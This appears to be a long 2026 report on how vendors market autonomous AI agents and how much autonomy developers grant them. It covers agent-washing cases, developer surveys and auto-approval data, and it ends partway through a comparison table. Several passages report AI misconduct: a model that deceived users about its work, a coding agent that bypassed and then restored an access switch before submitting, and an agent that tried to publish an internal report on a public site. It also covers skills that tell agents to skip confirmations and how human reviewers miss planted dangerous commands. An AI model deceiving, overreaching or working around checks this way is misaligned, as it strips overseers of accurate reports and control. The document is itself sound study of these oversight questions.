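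The timing may explain some of this caution. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched dots less than a day after it delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The delayed model had regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says that Altman and other executives went to some lengths to reassure people that dots ran on a better-behaved model. Vendors may be more willing to advertise control and approval when an agent has recently been in the news for misbehaving.

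Not all of the market turned cautious. In November, China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026) described a new architecture from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose stated aim was to make agents more autonomous.

### Coding agents and the review that looks like a demo

Vendors of coding agents mostly ask people to check the work afterwards. Google says its agent can write a feature, launch the application and test it in a browser "without synchronous human intervention", meaning that nobody has to be present. The agent produces what Google calls artifacts, such as plans, screenshots and recordings, and users can comment on them while it keeps working.

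Antigravity's settings were more cautious than the phrase. A setup walkthrough published by the company Altamira lists presets called agent-driven, agent-assisted and review-driven development, plus a custom option. The recommended preset was agent-assisted, in which the agent works on its own but checks with the user when it needs approval. Google has since released a second version, in which plan review is still available but the user has to ask for it. According to Google's tutorial, the agent writes an implementation plan when the user types "/plan", and the user then reviews it unless a setting tells the agent always to proceed.

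Cursor went further and made the review resemble a demo. Each cloud agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the developer's. In *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, Cursor promised "merge-ready" pull requests accompanied by videos, screenshots and logs. A heading in Cursor's *The next level of autonomy* reads "Demos over diffs". A diff is the line-by-line list of changes that reviewers traditionally read.

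A video is quicker to check than code, and seeing a feature work is real evidence that it works. But an agent's recording of its own successful test has some of the same weaknesses as a vendor's recording of a successful run. In one of Nelle and Robbins's examples, the agent bypassed a switch that controlled access to a page, then restored it before submitting its work. The bypass was harmless and they mention it openly, but someone who saw only the video and the final changes would probably not have known about it.

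For now, people at Cursor decide what ships, but Nelle and Robbins write that the company is working towards "self-driving codebases", in which agents merge pull requests, manage releases and monitor the live system. They say this will first require better tools and models. None of the other seven vendors said as plainly in their launches that they intend to remove the last human check.

### Claiming too much and granting too much

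A vendor can claim more autonomy than its agent has, or give the agent more autonomy than it should have. People tend to call both hype, but they hurt customers in different ways. An exaggerated claim leaves the buyer with an agent that needs constant help, while excess autonomy might leave the buyer with an agent that deletes the only copy of their passwords. The vendor can correct an exaggerated claim by toning it down or by giving the agent more freedom, but it can correct excess autonomy only by restricting the agent or making its mistakes less harmful.

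Correcting the first fault can therefore cause the second. Suppose a vendor sells an "autonomous" agent for paying invoices. The agent matches each invoice to an order and prepares the payment, but a clerk has to approve the payment before it is sent. A customer receives 200 invoices overnight and expects them to be paid by morning. Instead, the clerk finds 200 approval requests, and the customer correctly complains that the product isn't autonomous.

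The vendor could now change its website, which might lose it sales, or switch off the approvals, which might take an afternoon. Switching them off would make the advertising accurate without making the agent any better at its job. If the agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong and the clerk catches three quarters of those errors, removing the approvals would increase the company's wrong payments from one every two nights to two every night.

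Switching off the approvals might still be the right decision if wrong payments are small and suppliers return them promptly. But nothing in the story prompted anyone to check whether this was the case, because the vendor was trying to make its claim true and the customer was trying to get what the vendor had promised.

### Agent washing

The first fault is usually called agent washing. The research and advisory firm Gartner uses the term for relabelling ordinary automation, chatbots or assistants as agents. *Agent Washing* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, also applies it to companies that overstate how autonomous or reliable a real agent is, or that keep quiet about the risks of using one.

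In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling "agentic" AI were genuine. This widely repeated number was the judgement of Gartner's analysts, and the announcement included neither a list of the 130 nor a test that a reader could apply to a vendor. "Thousands" is also imprecise, since 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but 2.6% of 5,000. The estimate is reasonable evidence that relabelling was common in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about any particular product, and no evidence about the market at the end of 2026, when models can do far more.

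Gartner (2026) later gave a narrower and more useful warning to companies buying supply-chain planning software. It said in May 2026 that most of the software's "agentic" features made it easier to use, for example by interpreting questions or making recommendations, but did not change how companies made decisions. Gartner said that truly autonomous planning would mean the software generates the plans, picks the best one and carries it out without human intervention. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx said that vendors who promised this before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

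If the industry's best-known adviser reserves "true autonomy" for software with no person in the process, a vendor that keeps a useful approval step risks looking like a fake. Gartner doesn't encourage that reading. Snoeckx said that "the priority today is not full autonomy", and the firm recommended starting with tasks where errors do little harm, such as forecasting demand for products that sell steadily. It advised against using agents for negotiations between companies or for ethical judgements before 2027. A buyer who followed this advice would be choosing the level of autonomy by how much harm mistakes could do, contrary to the commercial argument that buyers fail to do this. But Gartner sells advice to careful buyers, so its clients may not be typical.

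### Regulators and the Air AI case

On 25 August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, announced a case against Air AI, a company that sold business coaching and a conversational AI sometimes called Odin. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests this may have been the first consumer-protection action over the marketing of agentic AI, or over claims that AI could replace employees.

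Air AI told customers that its product Odin could hold long phone conversations like a real person and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". It also said Odin would do a sales representative's job without anyone having to train, manage or motivate it. The FTC alleged that the product often could not place calls, schedule appointments or take down email addresses, and that customers had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask to get it working at all. According to the FTC, the company collected millions of dollars from entrepreneurs and small businesses, and some reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

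The FTC asked a federal court in Arizona for a temporary restraining order while it sought a longer-lasting injunction. The same day, it announced a proposed settlement in a similar case against the sellers of online stores that an "AI-backed bot" would supposedly run. The settlement's orders banned the defendants from selling business opportunities and imposed judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million, both partly suspended. Overstating what AI will do unaided can evidently ruin a small company.

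If the allegations are right, Air AI's agent had little autonomy, and customers had to work out most of what it should do. The case suggests that promising an AI employee who needs no managing brings in money even when the product barely works, but it isn't evidence that agents have too much freedom.

The FTC has since paid more attention to claims made to business customers. Many of its most recent AI cases concern such claims, according to Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), and the same standards of proof apply however sophisticated the buyer is. This matters for agents because employers buy so many of them. The FTC has also charged vendors that supply deceptive sales material for others to use. A vendor that gives its resellers a slide with the words "runs your support desk with no supervision" could be liable for how they use it.

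The National Advertising Division, an industry body, has criticised what it calls deceptive demonstrations, in which an advertisement implies performance that the AI can't consistently deliver. A demo that shows the best of ten takes without mentioning the other nine could easily fit that description. The division's decisions don't have the force of law, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them.

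All of these rules concern whether a product matches the claims made about it. The invoice vendor could comply equally well by correcting its website or by switching off the approvals.

### When the name changes how people use the product

A claim of autonomy can do harm even if nobody changes a setting, as a dispute about Tesla's cars shows. Tesla sold driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the driver had to keep watching the road. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that these names were misleading, and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced it would not suspend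 the licence.

This remedy changed the wording but not the cars. The wording matters because a driver who takes it literally may stop watching, which gives the car more autonomy than Tesla officially gave it. Similarly, someone whose employer has bought a "fully autonomous" agent might approve its requests without reading them, reasonably assuming that such an agent wouldn't need help. The vendor's exaggerated claim would then have led the user to grant the agent too much autonomy.

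The comparison has limits, because drivers who stop watching the road risk their own lives and so have a strong reason to doubt the name. Someone who skims an approval request often risks a colleague's files instead, so a misleading label might mislead users of an office agent more easily than it misleads drivers.

### What companies tell investors

Securities law covers both faults more evenly. In 2024, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission began bringing cases against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI, and it has made such misrepresentations a priority for its technology unit. Fleischaker reports that shareholders have also filed several class actions in 2026 accusing public companies of fraud over exaggerated AI claims.

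Debevoise argues that claims about agents are riskier than earlier claims about AI because they are easier to check. A claim like "Our AI assists with analysis" is too vague to disprove, but if a company announces that an agent "runs customer support workflows", a journalist or a former employee can find out how often staff stepped in. Debevoise advises companies not to market an agent as autonomous if it needs approval before it contacts anyone outside the company.

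Leaving out the risks can be as dangerous as inflating the claim. Agents can leak data, follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or act without leaving records that an auditor could use. A company may mislead investors if it boasts about how much its agents save but plays down such problems, even if every figure is right.

Suppose two companies tell investors that their agents answer customers' emails. At the first, staff approve every reply before it goes out, so the company has overstated its agents' autonomy. At the second, the agents send replies unaided but sometimes promise refunds that don't exist, which the company hasn't disclosed. If the first company removes the approvals to make its statement true, it risks ending up in the same position as the second. Of the rules discussed so far, only the duty to disclose risks gives a company a legal reason to hesitate before granting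 agents more autonomy to match its marketing. Even then, the company can keep the autonomy if it describes the danger honestly, and the duty protects shareholders rather than the customers who were promised refunds.

### How buyers and investors responded

A vendor's announcement is evidence of what the vendor thinks will sell, but evidence of what does sell is harder to find. The FTC's complaint against Air AI comes closest because, if the FTC's account is right, the product's performance can hardly explain the sales. However, Air AI was also selling coaching and the hope of a successful business, and its customers had little in common with an engineering department choosing a coding agent.

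Cursor's customers have moved towards agents. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many of them used tab completion, which suggests code as the developer types, as used agents. By the time the company released Cursor 3, a redesign built around managing several agents at once, twice as many used agents as tab completion. These company figures, reported in InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model*, don't show why people switched. Claims about autonomy may have persuaded them, but so may better models or an interface that made agents easier to find.

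Reactions to Cursor 3 were sharply divided. One Reddit user complained that the new view "makes you lose any connection to your code". Another argued that working through agents required so much reviewing, testing and switching between tasks that it was practically impossible to concentrate. Cursor kept its old editor available for those who preferred it. So even among customers who had mostly taken up agents, many didn't want a product organised around them.

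Professional reviews also don't separate the appeal of an agent's autonomy from the appeal of its capability. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, had tried other agents and was most impressed with dots, which he found highly capable, intuitive and focused on actual work. He might have liked them just as much if they had asked him more questions. Nearly all the evidence on launches has the same problem, because autonomy and capability arrive together. Someone who watches Operator shop from a handwritten list may be impressed that it can read the handwriting and find the right brand of oats, and having to tap to confirm the order wouldn't make that less impressive.

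A vendor could test fairly cheaply how the claim of autonomy affects sign-ups. It would tell half the visitors to its website that the agent asks before it acts, tell the other half that it never needs to ask, and compare how many in each group sign up. Software companies routinely run this kind of test, so some vendors may already know the answer.

There is even less evidence about investors. Debevoise describes growing market pressure on companies to announce agents with measurable results, but this is only its lawyers' impression. Cognition raised more money soon after Devin's launch videos, but venture capitalists usually see more of a company than its videos. The shareholder lawsuits might eventually provide better evidence. Investors who sue over a misleading statement generally have to show that it mattered to a reasonable investor and that they lost money when the truth came out.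 A court might therefore have to examine how the share price moved when a company claimed its agents were autonomous, and again when it emerged that people had been approving the work all along.

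## How much autonomy developers grant once they have the tools

The third premise of the commercial argument is that users keep or extend the autonomy a product offers them. Software developers are the best group to test this on because they adopted agents early and vendors have detailed records of their use. Those records show that many developers remove checks, although most say in surveys that they watch their agents closely.

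### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so users had to change the setting to give the agent more autonomy. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, meaning that the agent never waited for permission. The share was over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

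Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. A typical session has four turns, so the chance of at least one interruption per session would rise from about 19% to 31% if interruptions were independent.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and interrupting instead of approving each action. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help. Someone who stops a slow agent is at the keyboard, but may not be reading its commands. Interrupting also can't prevent an action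 that finishes before the user can react, such as deleting a branch.

The rise in auto-approval may not mean that individual users changed their habits. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Suppose these heavy users ran 40% of their sessions on auto-approve from the start, everyone else ran 15%, and heavy users accounted for a fifth of newcomers' sessions. The average would be 20% among newcomers and 40% at 750 sessions, even if nobody had come to trust the agent more. The rise probably reflects both changing habits and this difference between users, but the published curve doesn't separate them.

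### Testing the "deployment overhang"

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. Only the longest turn in a thousand grew to over 45 minutes, and that growth was evidence against the simplest explanation based on better models. Even those turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

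Anthropic inferred from this that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It put the longest turns at about 42 minutes and compared them with an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It also reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

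The comparison with METR is weak, as Anthropic largely admits. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent might need much less. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences. A 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent alone, since half the tasks would fail. A turn may also be short because the agent finished a small request in 45 seconds or stopped to ask a question, not because anyone held it back. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it, so some of the supposed gap comes from how Anthropic trained the model rather than from users' caution.

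The figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence, because people intervened less and got better results. But the models, the product and the staff's skill all changed during those months, and a task can count as successful even if the agent damaged something while doing it. A proper test would give the same tasks to the same agent with more and with less supervision, then compare both the finished work and any damage.

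If there was an overhang in early 2026, it counts against the commercial argument, because the typical user would have been giving agents too little autonomy. The heaviest users could still have been giving them too much in a minority of sessions.

### What the settings showed in June 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second threshold is easier to meet because one click is enough. Neither figure is directly comparable with the auto-approve curve from February, which divided users by experience and may have defined auto-approval differently.

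Of the terminal version's active users, 49.5% had saved a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything written in a particular programming language, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, at least about half of the people who wrote rules had let the agent run almost anything without a prompt.

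Some developers may not have meant to grant so much autonomy. For example, a developer who is tired of approving the same test script might write a rule that allows programs in the script's language. The tests would then run without a prompt, but so would nearly everything else, including a program that deletes the customer database. The settings data can't show how many users understood what their rules allowed.

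All of this happened while manual approval was still the default. Anthropic supplied the bypass mode and the "don't ask again" button but didn't switch them on. This is good evidence that many users extend an agent's autonomy, and that at least some of the demand for autonomy comes from them rather than the vendor.

The claim that users keep whatever autonomy they are offered is harder to check. The change of default in August 2026 could have tested it, because it moved users to auto mode if they had never chosen a mode. The claim would look doubtful if most of those who noticed had switched back, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many did.

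### What developers say they allow

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports much more caution. About 1,100 developers and other professionals answered its survey in late April 2026. 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents run on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system.

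The 63% and 60% results may not be independent. In Stack Overflow's chart of answers about working without intervention, 36% chose "never" and 24% chose "rarely", which adds up to 60%, not 63%. The 60% who block unapproved changes could well be the same people answering the same question. At the other end, 15% often let agents work autonomously while monitoring them closely, and 6% mostly let them work for long periods without intervening.

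The "never" option is also worded very strictly. It describes someone who reviews all output before the agent changes anything or opens any file. OpenAI's Codex, which a fifth of respondents had used recently, edits project files without asking by default. Some people who chose "never" probably meant that they check their agent's work carefully, not that they check it before every change. Respondents also volunteered through open recruitment, and Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) asked readers whether they were still "human-in-the-loop", which may have attracted people with strong views on the matter.

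*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about both their rules for AI agents and their habits. While 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

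Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes did look more closely at four of the riskier types of action. Only 20% of developers kept or audited a record of what their agents had done.

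Developers who granted agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The researchers point out that approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be reasonable. The findings also rely on self-reports from a small sample, which was left after the researchers removed duplicates, suspected bots and answers completed too quickly from 583 submissions.

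### How the records and the surveys can both be right

The studies mostly count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Sessions that started with checks bypassed | 25% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Users who had bypassed checks or chosen "don't ask again" | 62% |
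| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | People who rarely or never let agents run on autopilot | 63% |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval*, August to September 2026 | Developers who often approved some type of action without close review | 64% |

A few heavy users can account for a large share of sessions. Suppose 10 developers run 30 sessions a week each, always bypassing checks, and 90 developers run 10 each and never bypass them. The first group produces 300 of the 1,200 sessions, so a quarter of all sessions start without checks even though 90% of developers never allow this. Real use is at least that uneven. Over four weeks, the most engaged 10% of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two-thirds of its token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes). In that group, 86.6% had started a conversation with one agent while another was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between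 the median and the top 10%.

The share of sessions matters more than the share of developers when judging how agents affect other people, because an agent can delete a colleague's branch even if 90 other developers are careful.

People can also require approval and then give it carelessly. In the survey of 203 developers, 63% required approval or warnings and 64% often approved something without close review, so at least 27% did both. Those developers could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that they block unapproved changes. So could a developer who has clicked "don't ask again", since the agent then has standing approval. Someone who reads all their agent's pull requests may feel that nothing runs on autopilot, even if they have never looked at the commands that produced them.

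The remaining differences are probably due to who took part. Anthropic's records cover only Claude Code, while Stack Overflow's respondents used GitHub's Copilot more than any other coding assistant. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. The records are therefore better evidence of what happens in Claude Code, and the surveys of what developers want or think they ought to do.

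Developers want control over what agents can do, not simply less autonomy. Besides reliability, 59% of the responses about granting more autonomy in *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Neither a prompt before every command nor a bypass mode lets developers set such limits in advance.

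### From autocomplete to agents

Developers who use an agent at all hand over some decisions, whatever permissions they give it. In about a year, Cursor went from 2.5 autocomplete users for every agent user to two agent users for every autocomplete user, a fivefold change in the ratio. InfoQ reports that agents working on their own in the cloud produced 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's own engineers merged.

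With autocomplete, the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion before it enters the file. An agent might edit six files before the developer sees any of the changes. The developer has moved from approving lines to approving results, without anyone switching off a safety check. Cursor's ratio shows that many people accepted this change, but not whether they also let the agent run commands without asking first.

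JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July. They estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code without help in the previous month, but only around 22% put the share above 80%. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to be in that group, so heavy delegation isn't mainly due to inexperience.

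Developers also kept more control over planning than over execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Developers who know exactly what they want can safely delegate more of the coding. Experts got about 12 actions out of the agent per instruction, and novices got about five.

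Over the same months, the work shifted toward tasks that make those decisions riskier to hand over. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or changing its configuration, rose from 14% to 21%. Unlike a bug fix waiting in a pull request, a bad deployment may reach customers before a colleague reviews it.

### Instructions that spread through shared files

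Developers also adopt strangers' decisions about autonomy when they install skills. Skills are reusable files of instructions that many agents can load for a particular kind of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. A skill may tell the agent to get approval before an important step or to carry on without it.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million English-language skills from public repositories. They found that 5.8% contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, for example by telling the agent to skip a confirmation or discouraging it from stopping, while 16.9% contained one that tightened it. They also labelled by hand a sample of passages with wording related to oversight, of which 13.3% loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it.

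The people who write skills add checks more often than they remove them, which is hard to reconcile with a general rush towards autonomy. But someone who installed ten skills at random would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one with a loosening instruction, and about an 84% chance of getting at least one with a tightening instruction. The tightening instructions wouldn't necessarily offset the loosening ones, because they may apply to different actions. Loosening instructions were also more common in skills that run shell commands or install software, even after the researchers adjusted for how much oversight content each skill had, and those skills didn't have more tightening instructions to compensate. About 70% of the loosening instructions in the labelled sample applied in every situation, rather than only in, for example, a test environment.

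When every copy is counted, the share of skills with an instruction that loosens oversight falls slightly, from 5.8% to 5.4%, so copying doesn't favour the looser skills. But even when people edited a skill they had copied, they left its oversight instructions unchanged about 93% of the time. A small number of widely copied skills accounted for half of all the copies that loosened oversight. This supports the premise that users keep the autonomy they are given, although here it came from another developer, who had usually loosened oversight to save time.

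Sanko and Tian measured text, not what agents did. In Claude Code, a skill can't grant a permission that the surrounding software blocks, but it can discourage the agent from choosing to ask questions or steer it around a check that depends on the agent's cooperation. The counts are also rough. The software that classified most of the skills found about 61% of the loosening instructions in a test set, and about 30% of the instructions it flagged as loosening were not. The initial word search missed many instructions of both kinds, especially tightening ones, so the true totals are probably higher.

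### Trust, convenience, pressure and new users

Whether the extra autonomy is excessive depends partly on why people grant it. Someone who has watched an agent handle 200 similar tasks has a reason to stop approving each step. People may also stop because the prompts annoy them, which has nothing to do with how much damage the agent could do.

Learned trust would explain why experienced users auto-approve more and why Anthropic's staff intervened less as results improved. But if trust followed performance closely, autonomy should depend heavily on the kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work explained only about 2%. The other 70% could partly reflect developers adjusting autonomy to the task in their own ways,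 so this doesn't refute learned trust, but it does suggest that personal habit matters more than any shared view of which tasks are safe.

Convenience explains the broad rules and the "don't ask again" clicks better than trust does, since someone who trusted an agent with one job would have little reason to allow everything. It also explains why supervision seems to decrease as tasks get harder, because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds of them. Among customers who built their own agents on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One company, Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks entirely to avoid tiresome prompts.

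Employers also add pressure. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. One developer in the survey of 203 complained that the agent created more work than it saved, but said, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those respondents tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the link was weak. Stack Overflow found that 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, which may affect what executives expect from their staff. Developers under pressure to deliver more can save time by switching off approvals, even without an order to do so.

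Finally, the averages change when a tool's mix of users changes. JetBrains (2026) found that Cursor's share of developers fell from 18% in January to 12% in May–July, so any change in its users' average behavior may partly reflect who left. Claude Code has grown, and JetBrains thinks advanced users no longer make up most of its audience. Newcomers keep more of the checks on, so rapid growth can hide rising autonomy among people who have used the agent for a year. That may be why the typical turn stayed at 45 seconds while the longest turns nearly doubled in length.

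The newcomers also increasingly come from other professions. Among the users whose occupation Anthropic could infer, the fastest-growing groups outside software were in management, sales and law. A lawyer who uses an agent to find missing clauses in contracts may know what a good result looks like, but is less likely than a programmer to understand a shell command or edit a permissions file. Such users will probably keep the vendor's default.

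## Does human approval work? The case for removing prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that a classifier, instead of the user, approves most actions. Its stated reason was that people had largely stopped reading the prompts. If that is right, a new user who keeps the default loses no useful protection, and the change was a sensible fix rather than a commercially driven step toward too much autonomy.

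### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to approval requests as they pile up. It's a form of habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs without consequences. Researchers studied this with computer warnings long before coding agents existed. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

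Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at security warnings and ordinary software screens. Forty of the images appeared six times each. Over the six showings, activity fell steadily in visual areas and rose in areas that researchers link to mind-wandering. Warnings drew a stronger response than ordinary screens in a few regions, but the responses to both faded at about the same rate. Participants only had to say whether an image looked familiar, so the study is about attention rather than decisions.

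An agent's approval prompts cover different actions, such as running tests or installing a package, but they all appear in the same box with the same buttons, and the right answer is nearly always yes. A developer who has approved 60 harmless commands has learned, correctly, that the next one will probably be harmless too.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Yet 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, people who approve most prompts with little scrutiny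 may still check the few risky ones.

Some prompts would fail even if the user were rested and attentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Fewer prompts would help a tired user, but the user still couldn't tell what such a command would do.

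### From asking to auto mode

At the start of 2026, Claude Code users who were tired of permission prompts could either run the agent in a sandbox or turn on a setting that skipped every permission check. The sandbox was safe but needed new configuration for each thing the agent had to reach. Many people used the other setting despite the word "dangerously" in its name. In March, Anthropic offered auto mode as a middle option.

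With either automated approval or no approval, the agent works without stopping, so the two look alike to the user until the agent tries something harmful. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, which automates approval, blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

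For some users, auto mode is stricter than manual approval. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs. If a developer had told the agent to stop asking before it runs Python, auto mode checks those commands, which previously ran without a check.

Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans, which brought it to people who may never have seen a shell command.

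### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in its August announcement that they accepted 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are approving requests carelessly. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reader will approve 97 of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. As for the rise from 93% to 97%, users may have become more careless, or the agent may have become better at proposing sensible commands.

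Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. If users approved everything without reading it, they would not reject this many plans. At least some users therefore read what they are asked to approve when it's worth reading.

But a plan bundles many decisions. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, so the gap could arise even if people were no pickier about each step than about each command. Rejecting a plan can also just mean the user wants the feature built another way. Claude Code's option for this reads "No, keep planning", and choosing it takes little more than a sentence of explanation. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that plan review engages people, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous steps they catch.

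### The planted commands

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding session in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

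The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both stopped 137, the classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110. If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped each command, together they would have caught 89.6%, so human review at that level of attention would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

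Low catch rates make prompts a poor use of time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds on each prompt. At the testers' catch rate, the user would have to spend about ten hours answering roughly 7,400 prompts to stop one dangerous command.

Testers became less attentive as the sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, but fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have caught only about 17%, far below 89%. Perhaps they had brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, or found raw commands hard to judge.

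The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs, and someone whose job is to finish a session may see a prompt as an obstacle. Developers have more reason to stop at a command that would delete their own database. But people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make the real figure even lower. Anthropic also designed the comparison and chose commands that were clearly dangerous from their text, which a classifier that reads text should be good at spotting.

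The gap is large even with generous allowance for all this. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before more got through than with the testers. But the classifier would let through about twice as many as a developer who catches 95%, even if the agent attempted no more than before. In March, Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

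### Do people always do this badly?

Reviewers did much better in two independent experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

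*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe proposals. They rejected more when the prompt explained what the action would lead to.

| Study | Reviewers | How common the bad actions were | Share caught |
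|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers reading commands | 1 per session | 13.6% |
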